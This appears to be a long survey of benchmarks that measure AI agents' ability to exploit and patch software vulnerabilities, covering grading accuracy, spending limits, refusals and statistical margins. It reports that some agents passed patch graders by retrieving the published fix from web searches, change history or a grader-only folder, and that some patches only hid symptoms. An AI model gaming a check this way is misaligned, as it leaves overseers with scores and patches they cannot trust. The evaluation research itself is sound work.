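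The credited count depends on the accuracy of the judges. Normally, one judge built on GPT-5.5 and another built on Claude Opus 4.6 examine each captured flag, and people settle disagreements. To test the judges, two of the benchmark's authors independently labelled 59 runs and set aside one that neither could decide. Of the remaining 58 runs, 30 had used the intended bug and 28 had not. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the human labels on all 58. The Claude judge agreed on 56, giving a Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, of 0.93 out of 1. Across 313 runs in the main experiment, the two judges agreed with each other 93.9% of the time.

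In both of its errors, the Claude judge gave credit for an exploit of an unrelated bug. This matters because this judge alone graded Anthropic's runs, including those of Claude Mythos Preview. If it approves 2 in 28 such exploits, about five of Claude Mythos Preview's 157 solves are mistakes. Because the sample is small, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 23%. Even then, Claude Mythos Preview would keep about 136 solves, still more than GPT-5.5's 120.

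### Defences, time limits and missing solutions

The standard defences stopped most of the two best models' exploits. Claude Mythos Preview's solves fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Claude Mythos Preview's solves in V8 fell from 38 to 17, a proportionally smaller drop than in ordinary programs or the kernel.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the defences, because Wang, Schiller and colleagues reran only the tasks that a model had already solved, once each. Agents' results vary from run to run, so part of the drop probably comes from attempts that would have failed even with the defences off. On the other hand, a model might have solved a few tasks with the defences on that it had failed with them off, but the reruns excluded those tasks. Repeating the solved tasks without defences would show how much of the drop is due to chance.

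The two-hour limit also held scores down. It cut off GPT-5.5 on 36% of the tasks and Claude Mythos Preview on 24%. When Claude Mythos Preview had six hours, it was still solving more tasks at the end, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour.

The highest achievable score is unknown. Writing exploits is so difficult that many of the tasks have no known solution, and some of the bugs may be impossible to exploit. The models together solved 239 tasks across all the experiments, including the six-hour runs, so at least that many are solvable. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157, which is 17.5% of all tasks but 66% of those 239. The usual advice is to run a reference solution through the grader, but many of these tasks don't have one. A failure is therefore weak evidence about the model's ability unless some other agent has solved the task. The advantage of having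 no known solutions is that models can't have learned them. Some of the kernel bugs are an exception because they come from a competition that publishes its winning exploits.

### ExploitGym scores since May 2026

Scores have roughly doubled since the first results. The figures for Claude Opus 5 and the models below it come from OpenAI's model announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

| Model | ExploitGym score | Time limit |
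|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, original paper | 13.4% | 2 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, original paper | 17.5% | 2 hours |
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI's figure in June | 25.95% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 28.4% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | None |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 30.4% | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | None |

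GPT-5.5 appears twice in the table, and its second score is almost double its first. A different set-up evidently added more than 12 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Small gaps between scores are therefore meaningless unless the models were tested under the same conditions. OpenAI says removing the six-hour limit made little difference for its two newest models because they work fast.

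The set of tasks and the judging have changed too. Anthropic describes ExploitGym as having 869 tasks, 29 fewer than in the original paper, and doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic also uses the model under test as its own judge. The human check in May covered two judges, so it didn't measure how accurately newer models assess their own exploits. Adding a second judge from another company would be a simple safeguard.

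Even so, 42.4% is more than 365 tasks, whichever total OpenAI used. Only 239 had known solves in May, so well over 100 tasks with no known solve turned out to be solvable within four months. Claude Opus 5's results also support treating exploitation as a separate skill. Anthropic reports that the model became better at identifying vulnerabilities but remains substantially behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

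### Partial progress on ExploitBench

ExploitGym gives an agent zero whether it made no progress or almost succeeded. Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench, also from May 2026, measures how far each agent gets. It uses 41 bugs in V8, with all of V8's usual defences on, and gives the agent the patch and 300 steps per run. An agent can earn 16 flags, which are separate abilities rather than secret strings, arranged in five tiers. The table shows how many bugs each model reached each tier on in at least one of three runs.

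| Level reached | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggered the bug | 37 | 27 | 24 | 5 |
| Gained control of memory inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Gained abilities outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 usually failed to get past the sandbox, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely managed to trigger a bug. The top row is not very informative, because the patch shows the agent where the faulty code is.

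Lee and Brumley grade submissions with randomized challenges instead of judge models. Each challenge uses new random values. For example, the submission may have to report a number that the grader has just hidden in memory. The grader repeats this three times, and the submission must pass every round. In the main runs, 429 submissions contained fixed memory addresses, but none earned credit through them because such addresses stop working when the grader changes the memory layout.

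This approach is more repeatable than ExploitGym's, but the checks are specific to V8, so covering another program would mean designing new ones. Lee and Brumley also describe the higher-tier checks as running on the vulnerable version, which suggests that an exploit for a different flaw in that version would pass. ExploitGym uses a judge to catch such exploits. The two benchmarks complement each other because ExploitGym covers many more targets and ExploitBench gives more detail about one very difficult target.

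ExploitBench scores have also risen quickly, although developers report them differently. Anthropic counts complete exploits, and Claude Mythos 5.1 produced 222 in 410 runs, or 54%. OpenAI gives single percentages without defining them: 100% for GPT-6 Astra, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on this benchmark, so Anthropic's 54% and OpenAI's 70% must measure different things.

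OpenAI was concerned that its models had seen the bugs or their fixes in training, so it built a second version from 20 V8 vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. Contamination may explain part of the drop from 100%, but the new test also measures only whether the agent can run its own code, which some of the bugs may not allow. The 300-step limit particularly affected GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 11.5% in runs that hit fewer limits. During the test, GPT-6 Astra also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which it could not have learned from public records.

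## Tests of finding and repairing flaws

Patches are harder to verify than exploits. An agent that breaks into a program has proved the program was vulnerable, but a patch has to stop every variant of an attack, including variants nobody has tried, and leave the program working.

Suppose Shelfmark has three download pages, for cover images, reading lists and manuals, and the same bug on each page lets a reader fetch files from outside the intended folder. An attacker needs only one of these pages, but a defender has to find and fix all three while keeping downloads working. A grader that repeats the attack on one page would accept a patch that fixes that page and leaves the other two open.

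Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, call successful attacks "self-certifying" and think this is why offensive benchmarks have grown so quickly. Even when ExploitGym did not credit a flag, nobody disputed that the agent had gained access.

### From a stopped crash to unchanged behaviour

The simplest patch grader rebuilds the program, runs the input that used to crash it and passes the patch if the program no longer crashes. SEC-bench, a 2025 set of flaws in C and C++ programs, works this way, and it no longer separates strong agents. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of SEC-bench's 300 tasks.

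AutoPatchBench, which Meta (2025) released in April 2025 as part of CyberSecEval 4, contains 136 flaws from ARVO, a public collection of reproducible OSS-Fuzz bugs that includes the developers' fixes. The benchmark added two checks after the crash test. The grader first fuzzes the patched program for ten minutes to look for further crashes. It then runs the patched program and the developers' fixed version on the same inputs, and uses a debugger to compare arguments, return values and variables after the repaired code has run. A difference suggests the patch has changed what the program does.

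Meta tested this with a simple patch generator on 113 flaws, each with its cause in a single function. Models stopped the crash in about 60% of tasks, but their patches passed every check in only 5% to 11%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, fell from 61.1% to 5.3%. These scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do. The generator also limited the models by showing them only functions from the stack trace, the list of functions running when the program crashed. Still, the drop shows that stopping the crash is a lenient test of a patch.

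The comparison of program behaviour made mistakes of its own. Security experts reviewed 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had survived the fuzzing:

| Experts' verdict | Comparison accepted | Comparison rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong | 7 | 32 |

Only five of the 12 accepted patches were correct, and counting only those would lower the score on the 113 tasks from 11% to 4%. The comparison rejected no correct patch, but five correct patches are too few to show that it never would. Shen and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both expect it to reject some correct patches, since two correct programs can hold different intermediate values and still produce the same result. Meta tested its own model, Llama, among others, but drew no conclusion about which model did best.

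PatchBench, which Shen and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in September 2026, compares programs' final output instead of their internal values. For each of its 213 tasks, fuzzing produces two sets of inputs. The crashing inputs trigger the flaw in the vulnerable program but not in a version with a reference fix, which the researchers checked by hand. The harmless inputs crash neither version. To solve a task, a patch must prevent the crash on every crashing input, produce the same output as the reference version on the harmless inputs without causing new memory errors, and pass the project's own tests.

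| Agent | Original crash stopped | All crashing inputs stopped | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

The models in the last two rows both ran in the same open-source harness, OpenHands. GPT-5 scores 18 points higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash at stopping the original crash, but it has no lead under the full set of checks.

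The most common fault was patching the code that crashed instead of the code that caused the crash. Shen and colleagues give an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler sometimes packed a function's arguments incorrectly, and the program crashed later, when another component tried to read them. The agent added a check to the component that crashed, but the compiler kept packing arguments incorrectly, and similar calls elsewhere could still crash. Of the 81 patches by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol that stopped the original crash but failed PatchBench's other checks, 41 were incomplete checks of this kind.

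PatchBench is harder than a random sample of bugs because Shen and colleagues kept only flaws whose proper fix lies outside the functions in the stack trace, so the crash report tends to point the agent to the wrong place. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's score only slightly, from 59.2% to 61.5%.

Even this grader accepts some bad patches. In a manual review, 7.1% of the Codex patches that had passed left part of the cause in place. Counting these as failures would lower the score from 59.2% to about 55%. The method also needs a correct fix to compare against, which a defender facing a new flaw doesn't have. OpenAI supported the research with gifts, and agents built on its newest model came first and second, but the main finding, that older tests inflate such agents' scores, is unfavourable to OpenAI.

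### What the agent is told and where the flaws come from

Patching benchmarks also differ in how much of the defender's work they leave to the agent. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 CVEs, 230 of them with working test environments. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compare it with several later benchmarks, including the small ZeroDayBench.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Languages | Source of the flaws | What the agent is told |
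|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchEval | 230 | Go, JavaScript, Python | Public CVEs | A description of the flaw, and in one setting the faulty functions |
| CyberGym-E2E | 920 | C, C++ | Public OSS-Fuzz bugs | Either nothing about the flaw, or a crashing input and crash report |
| ZeroDayBench | 22 | Six | Flaws inserted into real programs | Five levels of information |
| PatchBench | 213 | C, C++ | Old bugs moved into newer versions | A crashing input and crash report |
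| CWE-bench | 250 | Eight | New flaws inserted into real programs | What the system does and what threats it faces |

In CyberGym-E2E, Shi and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without giving models the crashing input and crash report, and the models did much better with them. Given both, GPT-5.4 produced an acceptable patch for 87.1% of the flaws. When it had to find a flaw itself, it succeeded in 65.9% of tasks. On an earlier set of 615 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 82.3% to 19.2%, partly because more than half of its runs hit the $10 spending limit.

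The 65.9% is easier to reach than it sounds, because the agent in the harder setting can choose any flaw it finds. Its input has to crash the program, its patch has to stop that crash, and the developers' tests still have to pass. GPT-5.4's patch also stopped the crash the task was built around in only 22.2% of cases. Crediting other flaws makes sense because defenders benefit from fixing any of them, but it means that CyberGym-E2E and CWE-bench measure different things. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that a small fraction of the accepted patches block the crash where it occurs without fixing the underlying defect.

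On PatchEval, the best system in November 2025 repaired 53 of the 230 flaws, or 23.0%. Together, the systems repaired 98, only five of which every system could fix. Each patch had to pass a security test and a test of normal operation. Wei and colleagues also tried having a language model judge the patches, and found that it overlooked obvious errors and accepted patches that merely resembled the developers' fix. Several of these researchers work at ByteDance, which also develops language models.

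The fixes for public flaws are also public, so a model may have seen them in training. To look for signs of this, Shen and colleagues measured how closely agents' patches for SEC-bench resembled the developers' fixes, in both the changed lines and the code around them. On average, they found 25% of the patches similar enough to count as memorised, compared with 11% for the same models without an agent harness. They suspect that the extra context an agent gathers helps the model recall the fix.

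An agent that understands the code better might also arrive at the developers' solution without having memorized it, since many fixes are short and there are only so many ways to write a missing length check. Shi and colleagues found no significant difference in success rates between flaws disclosed before and after a model's training cutoff. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, succeeded on 19.4% of the older flaws and 18.8% of the newer ones.

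PatchBench guards against memorisation anyway by moving each old bug into the newest version of the program that could still contain it and rewriting the code around it, so that the original fix no longer applies. Close resemblance to the original fixes then fell to nearly zero. This makes simple copying unlikely on PatchBench, but it doesn't show how much copying took place on SEC-bench, because PatchBench's tasks are also harder.

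### CWE-bench

CWE-bench, published in November 2026, has 250 tasks covering 185 CWE types. For each task, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues took an open-source program that once had a real CVE and inserted new flaws. The agent receives the code and an audit request that describes the system and the threats it faces, but not the type of weakness, where it is or how many places it affects. The agent has an hour to edit the code, without internet access.

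Every program contains a flaw, which gives the agent an advantage over a real auditor. It also means the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent would needlessly change sound code. An agent gets no credit for repairing a flaw that the researchers didn't insert.

The score for one attempt is

R = S × F

S is 1 if the patched program blocks the researchers' exploits for the inserted flaws, and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if the program passes tests of its normal functions, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying them means that a patch passes only if it does both. For Shelfmark's three download pages, the results might be:

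| Patch | S | F | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs only the cover-image page | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Turns off all downloads | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Restricts all three pages to their own folders | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A patch that repaired two of the three pages would also score 0. This is reasonable for security, because an intruder could use the third page, but it means that an agent that nearly fixed the flaw gets the same score as one that never found it.

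A program computes S and F, so the same patch always gets the same result. Before finalising the graders, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had panels of AI judges examine patched programs. Each judge could build the program, run its tests and consider variants of the attack. People reviewed the attempts on which the panel and the grader disagreed. If the grader had accepted an incomplete repair, the researchers added tests. If it had rejected a sound repair because it looked different from theirs, they rewrote the check to test behaviour. Each grader also has to reject known fixes, such as the published patch for the program's original CVE, so an agent can't pass by remembering one.

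This is more care than most patching benchmarks describe, but the paper gives no error rate for the finished graders. Experts could estimate one by judging a sample of accepted and rejected patches, as in Meta's review. Outsiders could do this for the 100 public tasks, but not for the 150 that remain private.

Eleven agents made four attempts at each task. The table shows the top five and the lowest-scoring one. The last column is the average cost of an attempt divided by pass@1.

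| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Cost per attempt | Cost per passing patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 | $2.76 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 | $4.13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 | $5.69 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 | $6.03 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 | $0.07 |
| GLM 5.3 | 42.0% | 63.6% | $0.58 | $1.38 |

The top four models are effectively tied on pass@1, since the margins of error on their estimated abilities overlap. They differ more in consistency. GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks, more than any other model, and passed some but not all attempts on only 44. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all four on 132 tasks and had mixed results on 66, so it gained more from retries. Refusals count as failures.

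The models differ much more in cost than in skill. Four attempts at a task by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost about $0.16 and produce at least one good patch for 73.6% of the tasks. A single attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 costs $1.85 and succeeds 67.1% of the time. But a company auditing its own software has no grader to pick the good patch out of the four, so an engineer would have to do it, and a few minutes of the engineer's time would cost more than the cheaper model saves.

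Agents did best on cryptography and secrets, where GPT-6 Astra reached 79.5%. They did worst on trust boundaries and request handling, where the best score was 58.3%. This class includes programs that accept requests from sources they shouldn't trust. Each of the top four models led at least one of the ten classes of weakness. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude from this that a narrow benchmark can give a misleading ranking. That is plausible, but each class has only 17 to 40 tasks, so some of the differences in which model leads are probably due to chance. The benchmark also averages little more than one task per CWE type, so the results can't show whether an agent reliably handles any particular type.

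CWE-bench is still broader than PatchBench and CyberGym-E2E. It includes flaws from all ten categories in the OWASP Top 10, while the other two deal with memory errors and reach only one category. Employees of Collinear AI created CWE-bench, and the company tests other developers' agents on the benchmark's private tasks on request, so it benefits if CWE-bench becomes a standard.

### How often an accepted patch is wrong

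In October 2026, Le, Shi and Xing tested the graders themselves in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*. They gathered 112 old bugs from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust, along with the tests that each project's developers added with their fix. Such tests often cover cases close to the bug that older tests missed.

One of the bugs was in PHP, a language for building websites. Its range() function, which produces a list of numbers, could crash when given two values of different types. A patch that refuses all mixed types stops the crash and passes PHP's older tests. But range() is supposed to accept some mixtures, such as a number and text containing a number, so the patch would break websites that rely on this feature. The developers' new test checks one of these mixtures, and the patch fails it.

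Le and colleagues ran three generations of Claude on all 112 bugs with the same harness:

| Model | Known crash stopped | Older tests passed | Developers' new tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

About a third of Claude Opus 4.7's patches that stopped the crash failed the developers' new tests. The older tests caught very little, so a benchmark that relies on a project's existing tests may be hardly stricter than one that checks only for the crash. However, Le and colleagues note that some of the new tests may be incomplete or too narrow, and a narrow test can fail a safe patch that makes a different design choice.

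Manual review of patches produced similar results. For Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), researchers at Georgia Tech reviewed 630 patches from ten agent set-ups. The agents had tried to repair 63 crashes from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Depending on the set-up, roughly 20% to 40% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Most often, the faulty patches changed the program's normal behaviour. The next most common problem was that they hid the symptom. Reviewers disagreed about only four cases.

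On PatchBench, 39% of the crash-stopping patches from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol failed the stricter checks. Three groups using different methods have therefore estimated that between a fifth and two-fifths of apparently good patches are bad. Their agreement is partly luck, since the tasks and models differ and PatchBench selects misleading crashes. But it makes the problem hard to blame on one flawed benchmark.

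Graders also reject good patches. In one of Le and colleagues' cases, an agent correctly repaired the web framework Fiber and added its own test. That edit conflicted with the developers' test, which changed the same file, so the grader recorded a failure without running the developers' test. Such conflicts affected about 32% of cases in one full run. Restoring the original test files before adding the developers' versions solved the problem.

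In other cases, agents passed by finding the published fix through web searches, in a project's change history, or in a folder meant only for the grader. Of the 13 benchmarks and datasets that Le and colleagues surveyed, six supply programs with their full change history, where an agent may be able to look up the official fix.

### 1Password's six vulnerabilities

A much lower success rate comes from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). The company, which sells password-management software, chose six serious vulnerabilities disclosed between March and May 2026, in software including the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser and the mail server Exim. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made 6,480 attempts to patch them. 1Password excluded 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked for the official fix, and sorted the rest:

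| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Removed the vulnerability with no harmful side effects | 26.0% |
| Removed it but wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left it in place, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the patches in the first two groups were also fragile. They blocked the known route to the vulnerable code without fixing the flaw itself.

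Several factors help explain why these figures differ from the 67.1% on CWE-bench. 1Password chose vulnerabilities whose official fixes involved several files, functions or paths through the code, whereas the typical fix in CyberGym-E2E changes seven lines in one file. The models 1Password tested were also older than the leaders on CWE-bench. The result would rise from 26.0% to 46.1% if 1Password counted every patch that removed the vulnerability without adding another.

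Some of the instructions were deliberately wrong about the cause of the flaw or how to fix it, to imitate a mistaken developer. The models succeeded 15% of the time with wrong guidance and 31% with carefully checked guidance. Wrong guidance explains little of the gap with CWE-bench, because the models were far below 67.1% even with good guidance.

Six vulnerabilities are also a small sample, however many patches the models write for each. Success rates varied widely among them, so a different selection could have given a very different average. The Patch scores of up to 90% on BountyBench, from Zhang and colleagues, are too high because the grader tried only one known exploit.

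The grading adds more uncertainty. The full paper, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, reports that the two tested models graded their own and each other's patches. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a polemical blog post by flyingpenguin, collects the weaknesses that the paper itself records. The automatic grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. The official Linux fix used as the answer key contained an error, which the kernel's developers corrected soon afterwards. The same error appeared in 248 of the models' patches, and the graders caught it in 24 of them.

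In that case the grading made the models look better than they were. Mistakes in other cases could have raised or lowered the score, so 26.0% is a rough figure. It also has no human comparison, as flyingpenguin points out. The kernel developers' first fix would have failed a strict review, so the study can't show that the models patch worse than people.

1Password sells security products and used the study to introduce a new research team, so it stood to gain from a striking result. But it published all the patches and the grading software, which lets others check the work. It has since acknowledged feedback that its constraints, including default tool settings and cost limits, may have reduced the agents' performance.

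Anthropic, whose model was one of the two, told 1Password that the ability to write patches has outpaced the ability to verify them. It recommended checking patches by running the program, not just inspecting the code, and leaving the final decision to experts. Team Atlanta tested a cheaper method, in which a model was given several agents' patches for the same flaw, all of which had passed the automatic checks, and picked the one it judged best. On flaws where at least one agent had produced a wrong patch, this method matched or beat the best single agent. Using more than three candidates did not reliably improve the results.

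## Running a suite: harness, budget, refusals and isolation

A benchmark fixes the tasks and the grader, but each team that runs it picks a harness, a spending limit and a version of the model. Those choices can change a score by more than the difference between two competing models' scores.

### From configuration to score

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, developed Inspect, an open-source framework for running AI evaluations. Inspect Cyber is an add-on for tests in which agents carry out security tasks. According to AISI's announcement, *Inspect Cyber*, teams had been rewriting the same set-up code for every new benchmark, which slowed them down and made results hard to reproduce.

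A task in Inspect Cyber needs two configuration files, one for the evaluation and one for its infrastructure. For Shelfmark, the invented library catalogue, the first might hold the agent's instructions and the correct flag. The second would list the machine that runs the catalogue and the machine the agent works from. The tester can then write two variants, one that mentions a forgotten password and one that doesn't, to measure how much the hint helps without building a second environment. The package also encourages authors to verify that each task has a working solution. AISI has used it for CTF challenges and for cyber ranges, which simulate networks such as a company's.

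*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026) uses Inspect to run each model three times on each of 39 Cybench challenges, for a total of 117 runs per model. Inspect opens the challenge in an isolated environment and gives the agent a command line and Python. The agent reasons, runs a command, reads the output and repeats. When the record of the run fills 90% of the model's context window, Inspect condenses it. The agent can submit up to three answers, and the grader accepts any that contains the flag, ignoring case. If the model's usage reaches $2.10 before it submits a correct answer, the run stops and counts as a failure. The model's score is the average across its runs.

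Another team could change almost any of these settings and still call the result a Cybench score. Cybench originally allowed 15 steps and one attempt.

### Several benchmarks in one framework

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) combines existing and new benchmarks so that a tester can run them all from one place. Its five categories are CTF challenges, contests in which agents attack and defend at once, cyber ranges, knowledge quizzes, and a privacy test of whether a model finds and hides personal data. The first three run in containers and the other two as scripts.

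CAIBench has over 10,000 test items, but nearly all are multiple-choice questions. The hands-on part consists of 117 CTF challenges, 14 cyber range challenges and 10 attack-and-defence contests.

In the contests, two teams of agents receive identical vulnerable services. A team earns 100 points for capturing a flag from an ordinary account, 200 for one from an administrator's account, and 13 per round for keeping its own service working. Software checks the services every minute, so a team that protects itself by switching everything off loses points, much as a patch fails on CWE-bench if it disables the program.

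Alias Robotics, the company behind CAIBench, also entered its own model, alias1, which scored 89% on one of the quizzes and 31% on Cybench. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that models know more about security than they can apply. They may be right, but the two percentages aren't on a common scale, and a harder quiz would have narrowed the gap without any change in the model.

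They also report that the right combination of harness and model improved results in the contests by up to 2.6 times. This figure doesn't isolate the harness's effect, because each harness in the comparison ran a different model. It also compares alias1's best scores from four matches with each opponent's scores in its own match, on two of the easiest services. On average, alias1 in the company's harness got 69.6% of the points, and Claude Code and Codex got 42.6% each, a ratio of 1.6. When alias1 and GPT-5 used the same harness on all ten services, GPT-5 won four, lost two and drew four.

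Cybench gives a somewhat better comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 46% of the Cybench challenges in CAIBench's test and 60% in Anthropic's. The two teams used different subsets of the challenges and different limits, so the harness may account for only part of the difference.

### Money, steps and attempts

Kassianik and colleagues isolated the effect of the budget by going back through their logs and marking each completed run as a failure if the agent had spent more than $0.80 before finishing. The agents didn't know their budget, so a real $0.80 limit would probably have produced much the same results. An agent that knew its budget might have spent less.

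| Model | Cybench, $0.80 | Cybench, full run | BOTS, $0.80 | BOTS, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |

On Cybench, GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 36 points under the lower spending limit and by 20 in the full runs. The limit mattered less on BOTS, where models investigate old competition logs, and the models rank differently there. When Kassianik and colleagues raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 in a new BOTS run, its score rose by only 0.9 points, although it made almost 500 more tool calls. They suggest that extra money lets a CTF agent recover from false starts, whereas an investigating agent that has missed the key record mostly runs more searches.

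The unit in which a limit is set also favours some models over others. DeepSeek V4 Flash made an average of 145 tool calls per Cybench run and GPT-5.5 made 21, yet their costs were similar. Most models gained little after about 50 calls, but DeepSeek V4 Flash was still solving challenges after 800. A limit of 50 calls would have greatly lowered its score and barely changed GPT-5.5's.

Milner and colleagues' $3 spending limit is a doubtful explanation for their median of 36% on Cybench. Kassianik and colleagues allowed less spending and got 94% with GPT-5.5 and 76% with Claude Opus 4.8, two of the same models. Those two may have scored well above the median in Milner and colleagues' tests, but the gap is so large that the agent software or the test environment probably held scores down there.

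Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the model's skill. Six of MiniMax M3's 117 Cybench runs failed because its provider's service timed out or returned an error. Kassianik and colleagues counted them as failures because they wanted to measure the service a customer would get. If those runs had finished, the model's score of 76.5% could have been up to five points higher.

More attempts raise scores as well. With 30 attempts per challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 90% on Cybench to 100%.

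AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that fixed token budgets can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially newer ones, and says that some current evaluations need hundreds of millions of tokens.

### Refusals and models with fewer safeguards

Kassianik and colleagues counted a refused challenge as a failure. Their software ended a run if the provider's filter blocked a reply, or if the agent made no tool call and its text matched a list of phrases about apologies, inability or company policy. The list is imprecise because an agent that honestly reports being stuck could also match it.

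Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 Cybench runs before using any tools and scored 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and solved the other 11, for a score of 9.4%. It may have refused the harder or more alarming challenges, so its 11 solves don't show that it could have solved the rest.

Around 20 July, the researchers' account passed the first level of Trusted Verification, OpenAI's vetting scheme, and they ran the GPT-5.6 models again.

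| Model | Cybench before | Cybench after | BOTS before | BOTS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 85.5% | 92.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 72.6% | 83.7% | 71.2% |

Fewer refusals are the most likely explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's jump. But all three models also lost 12 to 14 points on BOTS, where they had refused nothing in the first run, so something else probably changed between the runs. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the differences to verification alone. The logs don't record the account's status, so a reader can't tell from the logs alone which kind of access produced which score.

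Developers avoid this problem by giving selected evaluators a model with fewer safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute, as a trusted partner, can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, so that its tests show the most a model can do. OpenAI does the same in its internal tests. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it can do without filters, because filters can fail and attackers look for ways around them.

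A security team choosing a product, by contrast, will use the model with the filters on, so for that team Claude Fable 5's 0% is a fair warning about attack exercises. The same model earned 88.4% of the points on BOTS and refused in five of 93 runs. Anyone publishing a score should therefore report which safeguards were active and how many runs ended in refusal.

### What 14 questions can show

Because large budgets and repeated runs cost money, many testers use fewer questions. The Inspect Evals version of CyberSecEval 4 has 7,883 test items in eight tasks. Projected from a small trial, one complete run would cost about $29 for GPT-5 mini, $213 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and $614 for all five models in the report. The team instead ran 183 items per model, which would reduce the total to about $14 if cost is proportional to the number of items.

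The malware analysis task has 609 questions, of which each model answered 14. Four models got three right, and GPT-5 mini got four.

Three out of 14 is 21.4%. The standard error estimates how far such a score would typically stray from the model's true score if the tester drew a different 14 questions. With p for the share correct and n for the number of questions, it is

√(p × (1 − p) / (n − 1)) = √(0.214 × 0.786 / 13) = 0.114

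or 11.4 percentage points. A 95% margin is about twice that. The next table shows how the margin would shrink if a model kept getting 21.4% right on more questions.

| Questions | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.114 | ±22 points |
| 100 | 0.041 | ±8 points |
| 280 | 0.025 | ±5 points |
| 609 | 0.017 | ±3 points |

With 14 questions, the simple margin runs from slightly below zero to 44%. The approximation breaks down for so few questions, which is why the lower end is an impossible negative score. The Wilson interval, a better method, gives roughly 8% to 48%. All the models' scores in this task fall well inside that range, so the results are not enough to rank them.

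GPT-5 mini leads by one question. If the true scores were 21.4% and 28.6%, a tester would need about 280 questions per model for a gap of that size to exceed the margin of error, and about 570, nearly the whole set, for an 80% chance of detecting it. These figures treat the models' answers as independent. Since every model gets the same questions, comparing them question by question would usually require fewer.

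Inspect Evals presents its results as a check that the software works and warns against treating them as a leaderboard. Fourteen questions are enough to test whether the harness loads a report, sends it to the model and reads the answer.

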